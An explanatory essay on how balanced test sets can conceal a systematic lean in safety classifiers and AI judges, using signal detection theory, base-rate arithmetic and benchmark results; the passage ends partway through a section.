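# How balanced test sets can hide a systematic lean that does harm at real base rates

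## Error rates, base rates and balanced test sets

Many AI systems sort cases into two kinds. A safety classifier separates harmful messages from harmless ones, a citation checker separates real references from invented ones, and a language model acting as a judge marks another model's answer as correct or wrong. Developers often test such systems on a balanced test set, which holds equal numbers of the two kinds, and report the share of cases the system got right. That score can hide a lean, a systematic tendency to favour one of the two answers regardless of the truth (psychologists call it response bias). The base rate, the share of cases that are of the kind the system is meant to detect, is 50% in a balanced set but often a few per cent or less in use. At such low base rates, a safety classifier that leans towards "harmful" may raise mostly false alarms, and one that leans towards "harmless"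 may miss much of the little harm there is, even though both did well on the test.

*HALLMARK* (2026) is a benchmark for language models that check whether the references in a paper are genuine. If 2% of references are bad, roughly 24 of every 25 that GPT-5.1 flags are false alarms. The 2% is an estimate, because published counts cover affected papers rather than individual references. The same problem arises in computer security. Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that false alarms limit how well software can detect break-ins more than missed attacks do.

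### Four outcomes and the measures built on them

A yes/no test has four possible outcomes. By convention, "positive" cases are the ones the system is meant to detect, so for a safety classifier a positive case is a harmful one.

| | The system flags the case | The system lets the case pass |
|---|---|---|
| The case is harmful | Hit (true positive) | Miss (false negative) |
| The case is harmless | False alarm (false positive) | Correct pass (true negative) |

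The common measures come from these four counts. The detection rate is the share of harmful cases that the system flags, or hits / (hits + misses). It is also called sensitivity, recall or the true positive rate. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the system flags, or false alarms / (false alarms + correct passes). Medical writers usually report specificity instead, which is one minus the false alarm rate. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, or hits / (hits + false alarms).

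The detection rate and the false alarm rate are each calculated within one row of the table, so neither changes when harmful cases become rarer, provided the mix of cases within each row stays the same. Precision is calculated down a column, which combines the rows, so it depends on the base rate while the other two do not, as *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) sets out. If a detector flags 90 of 100 harmful cases and 10 of 100 harmless ones, its precision is 90%. If another 100 harmless cases of the same sort are added, it raises 20 false alarms instead of 10 and its precision drops to 82%, although the detector has not changed.

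It is easy to mistake a detection rate for a precision. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, saw their fellow psychologists make this mistake. According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, those colleagues tended to treat the chance that a patient with a given diagnosis shows a sign as the chance that a patient with the sign has the diagnosis. The two chances can differ greatly when the diagnosis is rare.

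Balanced accuracy puts the two row measures into one number:

balanced accuracy = ½ × [detection rate + (1 − false alarm rate)]

This equals plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, when the test set has equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases. On other test sets the two can differ.

Many detectors compute a score for each case and flag the case if the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful cases but also raises more false alarms. *SITO* (Tuzhykov, 2026), a study that the software firm ImproveIT Solutions paid for, tested a commercial service that screens messages for fraud, bullying and similar harms and returns both a risk score and a recommended action. On English messages about gambling harm, the risk score separated the harmful cases from the harmless ones perfectly, but the recommended actions missed 14.4% of the harmful cases because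 the rule for acting on the score was too strict.

A change that improves overall accuracy may reduce detection at the threshold an operator needs. In *Reasoning's Razor* (2025), letting models reason step by step before answering raised their overall accuracy at detecting unsafe text. But with the threshold set so that only 1% of harmless text was flagged, one classifier detected 40.0% of unsafe text without reasoning and 13.8% with it.

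### Two detectors with the same score

Two invented detectors make the problem easy to follow. The eager detector flags 99% of harmful cases and 19% of harmless ones. The reluctant detector flags 81% of harmful cases and 1% of harmless ones. On a balanced test set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless items they produce these results:

| | Eager detector | Reluctant detector |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 99 | 81 |
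| Misses | 1 | 19 |
| False alarms | 19 | 1 |
| Correct passes | 81 | 99 |
| Right answers out of 200 | 180 | 180 |
| Balanced accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Precision on this set | 84% | 99% |

Each detector makes 20 mistakes, and the score counts all mistakes equally. Nearly all of the eager detector's mistakes are false alarms, while nearly all of the reluctant detector's are misses. In real traffic, where harm is rare, the eager detector's false alarms would far outnumber its correct detections, and the reluctant detector would still miss about a fifth of the harm.

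Precision differs between the two detectors on this test, but the eager detector's 84% looks respectable and gives little indication of how far precision would fall at a lower base rate. The F1 score, a kind of average of precision and detection rate that many benchmarks report, barely differs, at 0.91 for the eager detector and 0.89 for the reluctant one.

Such pairs of detectors exist in practice, though they are less symmetrical. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tested whether models can tell from the early steps of an AI agent's plan that the plan will end in something unethical. On equal numbers of ethical and unethical plans, Gemma3-27B and GPT-5.4 had similar F1 scores, 0.839 and 0.815. But at a base rate of 8%, Gemma3-27B had a precision of 35% and missed 14% of the unethical plans, while GPT-5.4 had a precision of 100% and missed 31%. The screening service that Tuzhykov tested resembles the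 reluctant detector. It flagged 88.6% of harmful English messages and 1.3% of harmless ones, and Tuzhykov concluded that it "errs towards missing harm".

The medical imaging paper *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) lists these limits of balanced accuracy: different pairs of error rates can produce the same value, it does not respond to changes in precision, and it does not account for one kind of mistake being worse than the other.

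There is a use for which these limits matter much less. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend the measure for choosing a judge whose task is to compare how often different AI models misbehave. If a share x of a model's answers truly break a rule, the judge will report the share

y = detection rate × x + false alarm rate × (1 − x)

The difference the detector measures between two models is therefore the true difference multiplied by the detection rate minus the false alarm rate. For both invented detectors that factor is 0.80, so either one measures a true gap of 10 percentage points as 8. The lean adds the same amount to both models' figures and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. This argument seems sound for ranking models, but it does not carry over to a detector that blocks messages or sends them to a moderator, because each false alarm then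 affects someone and is not cancelled by a comparison.

### Why test builders balance

Test builders have good reasons to use equal numbers, and they still do. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026), for instance, combined 32,460 samples from nine earlier datasets into a benchmark balanced between safe and unsafe content.

The most obvious reason to balance a test set is cost. At a base rate of 1%, a team that wants 100 harmful messages must label about 10,000 messages drawn at random. Collot and colleagues give safety violations as an example of behaviour that is rare and therefore expensive to collect. Medical researchers face the same problem. Holtman and colleagues, in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers* (2018), note that when a disease is rare, an ordinary study needs a very large sample to estimate a test's detection rate precisely.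 When Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues, in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers* (2016), evaluated hearing tests for children starting school, hearing loss was so uncommon that they felt they had to recruit children with and without it separately. Researchers can calculate the detection rate from one group and the false alarm rate from the other, but they can't calculate precision directly from this design or from a balanced AI benchmark, because they chose the proportion of the two groups themselves.

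Equal numbers also split a limited labelling budget evenly between the two error rates. The standard error of a rate p measured on n cases is about √(p(1 − p)/n). With 100 harmful and 100 harmless cases, a detection rate of 90% has a standard error of 3 percentage points. If the same total is split into 10 harmful and 190 harmless cases, that standard error rises to 9.5 points, while the one for the harmless cases falls only to about 2.

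When harm is rare, the false alarm rate matters more to an operator than precision across the two rates, and small differences in it matter a great deal. Tuzhykov's English test set for payment fraud had just over 100 harmless messages, and the service flagged none of them. With so few cases, that result is still compatible with an actual false alarm rate of up to 3.2%. Using the unfavourable ends of the margins of error, Tuzhykov calculated that precision at a 1% base rate could be as low as 19.5%, compared with the 100% estimated from the raw counts.

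The remaining reason to balance a test set is to stop a system from scoring well by always giving the same answer. If 5% of a test set is harmful, a system that lets everything pass is right 95% of the time and detects nothing. On a balanced set it is right 50% of the time, the same as chance. *HINTBench* (2026) tests whether models can spot risky behaviour in records of AI agents at work. It had the opposite imbalance, with 400 unsafe records and 136 safe ones, so always answering "unsafe" would have been right about 75% of the time. To rule out this explanation for high scores, the researchers rescored the models on the 136 safe records and an equal number of randomly chosen unsafe ones, using five random draws. The strongest models kept their high scores, while most of the specialised safety classifiers stayed near chance.

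Balancing the test set exposes a system that gives the same answer in every case, because it scores only 50%. Balancing does much less to expose the eager detector, which still scores 90% because it tells most cases apart correctly and its lean affects only the rest.

### What a disposition is

A lean of this second sort is a disposition, meaning a stable tendency in how a system resolves doubtful cases. Clear cases hardly reveal it. A bank's genuine fraud warning and a scammer's imitation may share most of their words, and a system that cannot tell them apart must still answer. Its disposition is whether it usually calls such messages harmful or usually lets them pass. The tendency is stable if it persists over many cases and repeated runs, even if some individual answers change. In Tuzhykov's study, 3.2% of cases got a different decision in at least one of three runs, which is few enough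 for an overall lean to persist.

The disposition may arise without anyone intending it, from a threshold set for another purpose or from the mix of training examples. *TWGuard* (2026) describes a safety classifier for Taiwanese users, trained on data in which 7.2% of the examples were unsafe. A second version, trained on a balanced mix, detected slightly more unsafe content and raised more false alarms. The version trained on the natural mix also had higher precision at most detection rates, so the training mix did more than shift the balance between misses and false alarms. Still, a developer who balances the training data just for tidiness can end up with a detector that flags more content.

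### The claim in five premises

The claim that a balanced test set can hide a harmful lean depends on five premises. The first is largely arithmetic, but the other four are empirical, so they can hold for one system and fail for another.

1. The balanced score does not register the lean. The two invented detectors show that this can happen. Whether it happens with a real system depends on how its two error rates trade off, and on whether one can distinguish a lean from a plain inability to tell the cases apart.

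2. Real use is lopsided. The unsafe share of 7.2% in the Taiwanese data is one indication, and *PreAct-Bench* puts malicious requests to language models at roughly 8%, while conceding that this is only a stand-in for how often models themselves misbehave. Some tasks are exempt. Collot and colleagues point out that a judge choosing the better of two answers works with labels that are balanced by nature.

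3. Error rates measured on the test carry over to use. Tuzhykov made most of the harmless messages deliberately hard, and the service flagged none of the 99 unrelated everyday messages in the set, so its false alarm rate on ordinary traffic may well be lower than the test suggests. The detection rate may not hold up either. It was 93.6% on messages written by one language model and 67.9% on a small set written by another.

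4. Nothing downstream corrects the lean. An operator can move the threshold, or have people check each flag before anything happens. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a review of methods for recognising AI-made images and video, recommends using detectors mainly to trigger a closer look. A lean towards flagging does less damage in such an arrangement, as long as the reviewers can keep up.

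5. The costs of the errors do not justify the lean. If a miss is many times worse than a false alarm, an eager detector may be exactly what its operator should want, even when most of its flags are wrong. If a false alarm means that a service refuses a legitimate request, and it handles millions of them, the reluctant detector may be the better choice despite the harm it lets through.

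## How a lean differs from a lack of skill

A classifier may make many mistakes because it is poor at telling harmful messages from harmless ones. Or it may tell them apart quite well but make mistakes because its threshold is too low or too high. Poor skill calls for a better model, while a lean may need only a new threshold. Signal detection theory, which Green and Swets set out in an influential 1966 book, measures skill and lean separately. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, regard this separation as the theory's major contribution to psychology.

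Instructions to a jury about the meaning of "reasonable doubt" change how willing jurors are to convict, but not how well they tell guilty defendants from innocent ones. In 1949 the president of a radiologists' society reported that radiologists sometimes disagreed about how to classify the same X-ray, which seemed mysterious at the time. They disagreed partly because some of them needed less evidence than others to call an image abnormal.

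### Two curves and a threshold

Suppose a classifier scores every message by how harmful it looks. Most harmless messages score near some typical value and a few score much higher or lower, so their scores form a bell curve. The scores of harmful messages form another bell curve further to the right. The curves overlap because some harmless messages look worse than some harmful ones. The detection rate is the share of the harmful curve to the right of the threshold, and the false alarm rate is the share of the harmless curve to the right of it.

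Skill is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations and written d′ ("d-prime"). At d′ = 0 the curves coincide and the score is worthless, while at d′ = 3 they overlap only a little.

The lean is the distance from the midpoint between the peaks to the threshold, in the same units. It is written c, for "criterion", the psychologists' word for a threshold. When c is 0, the threshold is at the midpoint and the two error rates are equal. When c is negative, the classifier leans towards flagging messages, and when c is positive, it leans towards letting them pass. The midpoint is neutral but not always best, because the ideal threshold depends on the base rate and on how much harm each type of error does, as *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* explains.

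Anyone who knows the two error rates can work out both numbers. Let z(p) be the point, in standard deviations from the peak, below which a share p of a bell curve lies. Then

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

For the eager detector of the previous section, z(0.99) is 2.33 and z(0.19) is −0.88, which gives d′ = 3.2 and c = −0.72. The reluctant detector, with rates of 81% and 1%, also has d′ = 3.2, but its c is +0.72. The two detectors are equally skilled and differ only in their thresholds. With the threshold midway, either would score 94.5% on a balanced set instead of 90%.

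These formulas assume that both curves are bell-shaped and equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that a tester cannot check this from yes/no answers alone, and that equal width is often doubtful. If the assumption is wrong, d′ can change when only the lean has changed. *Measuring memory is harder than you think* (2023) describes a similar problem with yes/no memory tests, whose scoring depends on a distribution of memory signals that nobody can observe. The problem is smaller for a classifier whose scores are available, because a tester can try many thresholds and see how the error rates change. For a system that answers only yes or no, d′ and c are approximate, and the two error rates are more reliable evidence.

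### Why a small lean barely lowers the score

In this model the detection rate is Φ(d′/2 − c), where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations. One minus the false alarm rate is Φ(d′/2 + c). Balanced accuracy is the average of the two:

balanced accuracy = ½ × [Φ(d′/2 − c) + Φ(d′/2 + c)]

As c drops below zero, the first term rises and the second falls. The slope of the whole expression is

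½ × [φ(d′/2 + c) − φ(d′/2 − c)]

where φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x. At c = 0 the two heights are equal and the slope is zero.

The reason is easy to see on the chart. The midpoint is where the two curves cross, so just beside it a balanced set holds as many harmful messages as harmless ones. If a developer moves the threshold slightly to the left, the classifier gains about one hit for every extra false alarm, and the number of right answers hardly changes. The score is flat at its peak, and a small lean lowers it by only about

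(d′/4) × φ(d′/2) × c²

The loss of accuracy on a balanced test set grows with the square of the lean, so halving the lean cuts the loss to a quarter. The false alarm rate, however, rises as soon as the threshold moves, by roughly φ(d′/2) times the lean. The figures below are for a classifier with d′ = 3.

| Lean (c) | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.3% | 6.7% | 93.3% |
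| −0.1 | 94.5% | 8.1% | 93.2% |
| −0.3 | 96.4% | 11.5% | 92.5% |
| −0.6 | 98.2% | 18.4% | 89.9% |
| −1.0 | 99.4% | 30.9% | 84.3% |

A lean of −0.3 raises the false alarm rate from 6.7% to 11.5%, an increase of more than two thirds, but lowers balanced accuracy by less than one percentage point. On a balanced test set of 200 items, the classifier gets about 185 right instead of 187, and the score's standard error is about 1.8 points, twice that loss. Running both thresholds on the same 200 items hardly makes the loss easier to detect, because about eight answers change, three for the better and five for the worse, and chance could easily produce that split.

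The loss doesn't reach one standard error until the lean is about −0.43, and by then the false alarm rate has more than doubled, to 14%. A lean of the same size in the other direction causes the same loss, but raises the miss rate instead. A larger test set would reveal smaller losses.

Even an obvious loss of accuracy doesn't show whether the cause is a lean or a lack of skill. With d′ = 3 and c = −1.5, a classifier flags half of all harmless messages and scores 75% on a balanced test set. A much less skilled classifier, with d′ = 1.35 and no lean, also scores 75%. A developer who has only the score can't tell whether to train a better model or move the threshold.

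### Exact ties

A lean can also hide when someone compares two different systems, and here it need not be small. Balanced accuracy depends only on the gap between the detection rate and the false alarm rate:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (1 + J), where J = detection rate − false alarm rate

Youden (1950), in *Index for rating diagnostic tests*, wanted an objective way to rate medical tests and to decide whether two tests really differ in how well they separate the sick from the healthy. His measure, J, is now known as Youden's index, and it also determines how useful a judge is for comparing models. Systems with the same J have the same balanced accuracy, even if they make different mixes of errors. On a chart with the false alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical axis, they lie on one straight line that rises at 45 degrees.

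The textbook chapter *Binary diagnostic tests* illustrates this with two tests that share a J of 0.6 although one detects 90% of cases and the other 70%. Another pair, from University of Birmingham course notes titled *Signal Detection Theory*, happens to lie on the same line. All four score 80%:

| Detection rate | False alarm rate | Balanced accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10% | 80% | 1.81 | +0.38 |
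| 80% | 20% | 80% | 1.68 | 0 |
| 90% | 30% | 80% | 1.81 | −0.38 |
| 98% | 38% | 80% | 2.36 | −0.87 |

The system in the last row has the most skill, but its lean cancels the whole advantage. With its threshold midway, it would score 88%. Stanislaw and Todorov accordingly list both the proportion of correct answers and the detection rate minus the false alarm rate among the measures that mix skill with lean.

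A very high score does rule out a large false alarm rate. Since the detection rate cannot exceed 100%, the false alarm rate cannot exceed 1 − J, which is twice the amount by which balanced accuracy falls short of 100%. A score of 90% allows any false alarm rate from 0 to 20%, and a score of 99% allows any from 0 to 2%. Whether 2% is small enough depends on how rare harm is.

### Real moderators with similar scores

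*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that such near-ties occur among real models. Hu took seven existing safety benchmarks, whose topics include harmful requests, toxic dialogue, everyday moral judgments and harmless questions that sound dangerous. From each, Hu drew about 200 items, roughly half of them harmful, for a total of about 1,400. For every item, each model had the same two options, (A) flag the content or (B) do not. The table lists nine of the general-purpose models. Its last two columns are approximate because they apply the formulas above to Hu's average error rates.

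| Model | Accuracy | False alarm rate | Miss rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86.4% | 18.6% | 8.7% | 2.25 | −0.23 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 85.6% | 9.7% | 19.4% | 2.16 | +0.22 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 84.7% | 5.7% | 24.9% | 2.26 | +0.45 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 82.7% | 27.2% | 7.5% | 2.05 | −0.42 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 81.5% | 16.5% | 20.8% | 1.79 | +0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.5% | 15.1% | 26.1% | 1.67 | +0.20 |
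| Mistral-7B | 74.5% | 40.3% | 10.2% | 1.52 | −0.51 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 67.8% | 9.8% | 54.1% | 1.19 | +0.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.6% | 84.8% | 7.7% | 0.40 | −1.23 |

Qwen2.5-32B and gpt-5.4-mini differ by 0.8 points of accuracy, less than the standard error of about 0.9 points that each score carries on a set of this size. Yet Qwen2.5-32B raises almost twice as many false alarms, and gpt-5.4-mini misses more than twice as much harmful content. Against gpt-4.1-mini the contrast is sharper still. By this estimate the two models have the same skill, and a gap of 1.7 points in accuracy conceals a false alarm rate more than three times as high for Qwen2.5-32B. An operator who picked the most accurate model would get those false alarms without any warning from the score. (Hu ran Qwen2.5-32B only once and at mixed numerical precision, and left it out of the main ranking for that reason. The two OpenAI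 models also had a single run each.)

At the extremes, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless content and OLMo-2-7B let 54% of harmful content through. These leans are not sampling noise, since the error rates barely changed when Hu repeated runs with three random seeds, and leaving out any one of the seven benchmarks did not change the direction of any model's lean.

The direction of a model's lean can differ between benchmarks, though. Mistral-7B flagged 65% of harmless items from the Aegis benchmark and missed 4% of harmful ones, but on BeaverTails it flagged 22% and missed 38%. Some of this difference may come from the labels. When two other language models relabelled a sample of items, they agreed closely with the original labels on most benchmarks but noticeably less on Aegis, so some of the false alarms there may be defensible.

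The wording of the question also affects the lean, and changing it produced what may be the study's clearest case of concealment. Hu swapped the two answer letters, so that (A) now meant "do not flag", and retested four models on three of the benchmarks. On the WildGuard benchmark, Gemma-2-9B's false alarm rate fell from 25% to 6% and its miss rate rose from 12% to 30%. The model had switched from leaning towards flagging to leaning towards passing, but its balanced accuracy barely changed, from 81.5% to 82%. OLMo-2-7B swung even further on the moral judgments, from missing 80% of the immoral actions to wrongly flagging 73% of the acceptable ones, while its balanced accuracy rose only from 58.5% to 62.5%.

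Exchanging the answer letters cut Llama-3.1-8B's false alarm rate from 97% to 33% on XSTest, a benchmark of harmless questions that sound dangerous and their harmful counterparts. Its miss rate rose only from 0 to 3%, and its balanced accuracy rose from about 52% to 82%. The model could tell the two kinds of question apart despite its low first score, and much of its apparent tendency to flag questions was a tendency to answer "(A)". Such a lean depends on both the model and the prompt, so a developer may be able to remove much of it without retraining. Rewording the instructions while keeping the letters in place had less effect, and the lean kept the same direction in 11 of 12 comparisons.

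A good calibration score can also hide a lean. Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated probabilities and how often it is right. Among the five models in Hu's main ranking, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest calibration error and the highest miss rate. Its calibration error was small on harmless items and about five times as large on harmful ones, but pooling the items hid the difference. Hu also tried temperature scaling, a standard repair that makes a model's probabilities less extreme by dividing their log-odds by a constant. This cut calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 but changed none of the decisions, so every lean stayed the same.

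### Guard models that let too much pass

General-purpose models in Hu's study leaned in both directions. Guard models, which are built to screen content, may lean one way more often than the other. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guard models on more than 100,000 examples in eight domains, such as finance, education and social media. They collected over 150 real policy documents and had language models write examples that break particular rules. For each unsafe example, they also generated a safe one on the same topic, so the set is balanced.

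In the social media domain, the guards' average precision was 70.1% and their average detection rate was 47.9%. On a balanced set, this pattern points to a lean towards passing items. Both measures have the same numerator, the harmful items caught, so precision is higher only if a guard flags fewer items than are harmful. Such a guard misses more harmful items than it flags harmless ones. Kang and colleagues call this lean a conservative bias and report it across domains.

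The averages correspond to a false alarm rate of roughly 20%, a d′ of about 0.8 and a c of about +0.4. So the typical guard leaned towards passing, but it also had little skill on these examples, and moving its threshold would have exchanged many misses for many false alarms. Not every guard leaned this way. On messaging platforms, WildGuard had a detection rate of 85.1% and an F1 score of 76.0%. F1 lies between precision and the detection rate, so WildGuard's precision must have been below 76.0%, which indicates a lean towards flagging. Granite Guardian (3B) shows the same pattern.

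Some of the misses may also not reflect a lean in the sense of signal detection theory. The benchmark covers more than 400 categories of risk, and many guards were built for a much shorter list. On Instagram's rules, the guards' average F1 score was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for misrepresenting one's identity. A guard whose developers never treated false identities as a violation will probably score such messages too low for a slightly lower threshold to catch them. Hu found a similar case in ShieldGemma, whose policy covers just four types of harm. It missed 50.2% of harmful items and flagged only 3.8% of harmless ones. A missed message does the same harm whatever the cause, but a developer needs to know the cause to decide whether to move the threshold or widen the training data.

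### Whether balancing exposes a lean

Balancing a test set is meant to stop a system from raising its score by favouring one answer, and Hu balanced Safety-Flag partly for this reason. One could therefore object that the argument above gets the purpose of balancing backwards.

The objection is right for extreme leans, as *RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows. The researchers gave language models the rules of an invented formal grammar and asked whether a string of symbols obeyed them. They weighted valid and invalid strings equally in the score to penalise models that wrongly favour one answer, as several models did. As the strings grew longer, gpt-4.1-nano and gpt-4.1-mini answered "yes" more and more often, until nearly all their answers to strings of 50 symbols were "yes". The larger gpt-4.1 mostly answered "no" at every length. Class-balanced accuracy was 54.1% for gpt-4.1-nano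 and 53.9% for gpt-4.1, little better than chance, so neither model gained much from favouring one answer.

But those two scores are also nearly identical, although the models lean in opposite directions. Balancing showed that both were doing badly, but not which way either leaned or how much of the failure was due to a lean. Petty and colleagues found that out by measuring accuracy separately on the two kinds of string. In this task, a lack of skill also seems to make the lean appear. When a string was too long for a model to work through, the model tended to guess, and it mostly guessed the same answer.

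Macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two kinds of case, can also help reveal an extreme lean. A system that always gives the same answer on a balanced set has an accuracy of 50% but a macro F1 of 33%. The small model gemma-3-1b came close to this on RELIC, with an accuracy of 48.8% and a macro F1 of 30.9%. When a lean is moderate, macro F1 stays too close to accuracy to reveal it. In Safety-Flag, Qwen2.5-32B had an accuracy of 86.4% and a macro F1 of 86.3%, and gpt-5.4-mini had an accuracy of 85.6% and a macro F1 of 85.3%.

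A balanced test set can therefore reveal a moderate lean, often with no extra data, if the two error rates are reported separately. It holds enough cases of each kind to estimate both rates, and the lean is hidden only when someone averages them into one score. In the earlier example of a classifier with d′ = 3 and c = −0.3, the score on 200 items was half a standard error below its peak, too little to notice. But the same 200 answers contain about 12 false alarms and 4 misses, a split that a classifier with no lean would rarely produce.

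## What a lopsided base rate does to a lean

A detector's two error rates show which way it leans, but the damage depends on how many harmful and harmless cases it processes. A false alarm rate of 10% means 10 false alarms in 100 harmless messages, and 100,000 in a million harmless messages.

### Precision and the overall error rate

Let π stand for the base rate. Out of N cases, πN are harmful and (1 − π)N are harmless. The detector correctly flags πN × detection rate of them and wrongly flags (1 − π)N × false alarm rate. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of the two, and N cancels:

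precision = (π × detection rate) / [π × detection rate + (1 − π) × false alarm rate]

Statisticians call this Bayes' rule. It is easier to work with as odds:

correct flags per false alarm = [π / (1 − π)] × [detection rate / false alarm rate]

The odds that a flag is right equal the ratio of harmful to harmless cases in the traffic, multiplied by the ratio of the detector's hit rate to its false alarm rate. The second ratio is 99%/19%, or 5.2, for the eager detector and 81%/1%, or 81, for the reluctant one. On a balanced set the first ratio is 1, so the odds are 5.2 and 81. If one case in 1,000 is harmful, the first ratio drops to 1/999, and false alarms outnumber correct flags for both detectors.

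*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000), a longer version of the 1999 paper on detecting break-ins, gives a medical example. A test is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because about 100 healthy people test positive for every sick person who does.

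The share of all cases that the detector gets wrong follows from the same counts:

overall error rate = π × (1 − detection rate) + (1 − π) × false alarm rate

The overall error rate equals one minus balanced accuracy when the base rate π is 50%. At a base rate of 0.1%, the false alarm rate carries 999 times the weight of the miss rate.

### A million conversations

Suppose each of the two invented detectors screens a million conversations, of which 1,000 are harmful.

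| | Eager detector | Reluctant detector |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations caught | 990 | 810 |
| Harmful conversations missed | 10 | 190 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 189,810 | 9,990 |
| Precision | 0.5% | 7.5% |
| Share of all conversations judged correctly | 81.0% | 99.0% |

Both detectors scored 90% on the balanced test set. In this traffic, the eager one raises about 192 false alarms for every harmful conversation it catches, and the reluctant one raises about 12. If a moderator needs a minute to check each flag, the eager detector creates 3,180 hours of work and the reluctant one 180 hours. Even the reluctant detector is wrong in more than nine flags out of ten, so the rarity of harmful conversations causes much of the problem by itself.

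A much milder lean also does harm at this base rate. The previous section described a classifier with d′ = 3 whose lean of −0.3 was too small to notice in its score on 200 balanced items. Without the lean, it would catch 933 of the 1,000 harmful conversations and wrongly flag about 66,700 harmless ones. With the lean, it catches 31 more harmful conversations, for a total of 964, but wrongly flags about 48,000 more harmless ones, for a total of about 115,000.

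### The price of one more catch

The comparison between the eager and the reluctant detector is an instance of a general rule. Detectors tied on balanced accuracy have the same gap between detection rate and false alarm rate, so if one has a detection rate higher by some amount δ, its false alarm rate must also be higher by δ. Among N cases it catches πNδ more harmful ones and wrongly flags (1 − π)Nδ more harmless ones. Dividing the second number by the first gives the price of each extra catch:

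extra false alarms per extra catch = (1 − π) / π

The size of the lean and the detectors' skill both cancel out of the ratio of extra false alarms to extra catches. In the million conversations, the eager detector catches 180 more harmful ones than the reluctant detector and raises 179,820 more false alarms, or 999 extra false alarms for each extra catch.

| Base rate | Extra false alarms per extra catch | Precision, eager | Precision, reluctant | Overall error rate, eager | Overall error rate, reluctant |
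|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 84% | 99% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 10% | 9 | 37% | 90% | 17.2% | 2.8% |
| 1% | 99 | 5% | 45% | 18.8% | 1.2% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 0.5% | 7.5% | 19.0% | 1.0% |

Balanced accuracy treats one extra catch as worth exactly one extra false alarm. Detectors with the same balanced accuracy trade the two at that rate only when the base rate is 50%. At a base rate of 1%, the detector that flags more raises 99 extra false alarms for each extra catch, and at 0.1% it raises 999. An operator who picks between tied detectors by tossing a coin ignores this difference. Whether the extra catches justify the false alarms depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

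If two detectors are not exactly tied, the number of extra false alarms for each extra catch is (1 − π)/π times the difference in false alarm rates, divided by the difference in detection rates, where π is the base rate. In Hu's study of moderators, for instance, Qwen2.5-32B detected 10.7 percentage points more of the harmful items than gpt-5.4-mini and wrongly flagged 8.9 points more of the harmless ones. If those rates carried over to a million messages with a base rate of 1%, Qwen2.5-32B would make 1,070 more catches and raise about 88,000 more false alarms, or about 82 for each extra catch.

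### Too many alarms

When most cases are harmless, a detector that leans towards flagging tends to err against the most common class. Its false flags affect the people who make up most of the traffic, or the reviewers who must sort through them.

Axelsson worked through what this means for software that reads a computer system's logs and warns of break-ins. The example is a small site with a few dozen machines and users, which records about a million log entries a day. One or two attempted intrusions happen daily, and each leaves traces in about ten entries. With two intrusions a day, about 20 of the million entries show traces of an intrusion, a base rate of 2 in 100,000. One security officer, who probably has other duties, must deal with the alarms.

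Even if the software detected every intrusion, it would need a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 to reach a precision of 66%. If it detected only 70% of intrusions at that false alarm rate, precision would fall to 58%. But if it detected all of them with a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, precision would be about 2%. Axelsson therefore concludes that false alarms are the main limit on such software.

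Axelsson acknowledged that the base rate in this example is an assumption, but the conclusion does not depend much on the exact figure. With ten times as many intrusions, a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 would still give a precision of only 17%. Axelsson compared the requirement with published test results and found that several detectors had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high. A few came close, though one of them was tested on simulated network traffic.

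Too many false alarms can also cause misses. Axelsson took studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants to suggest that most people lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. Nobody had yet run such experiments in computer security, but Axelsson expected a security officer to learn to ignore the alarms, including the real ones. Axelsson also cites a 1948 source for the advice that burglars should break in during normal working hours, when staff are used to false alarms and less likely to react. The eager detector itself misses only 1% of harmful cases, but people may fail to act on a much larger share.

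*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the resulting dilemma for a company. Acting on every alarm is expensive because so many are false, but ignoring them makes the system useless. The paper proposes waiting-time policies for deciding how to respond.

Precision can be poor even when the condition is fairly common. *The Ability of the Hopkins Symptom Checklist-5 to Identify Generalized Anxiety Disorder* (2025) evaluated a short anxiety and depression questionnaire in the general population and found high detection rates and a low false alarm rate. Yet of every 100 people who filled it in, about 16 scored above the cut-off, and only 3 of those had a diagnosis of either disorder. The other 13 may well have had troubling symptoms, but 16% would still be a large overestimate of the share of people with a disorder.

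### Too few alarms and an excellent score

When harm is rare, a detector's lean towards passing cases is a lean towards the common class. The detector makes few mistakes because there are few harmful cases to miss, so those mistakes are hard to see in a random sample of real traffic.

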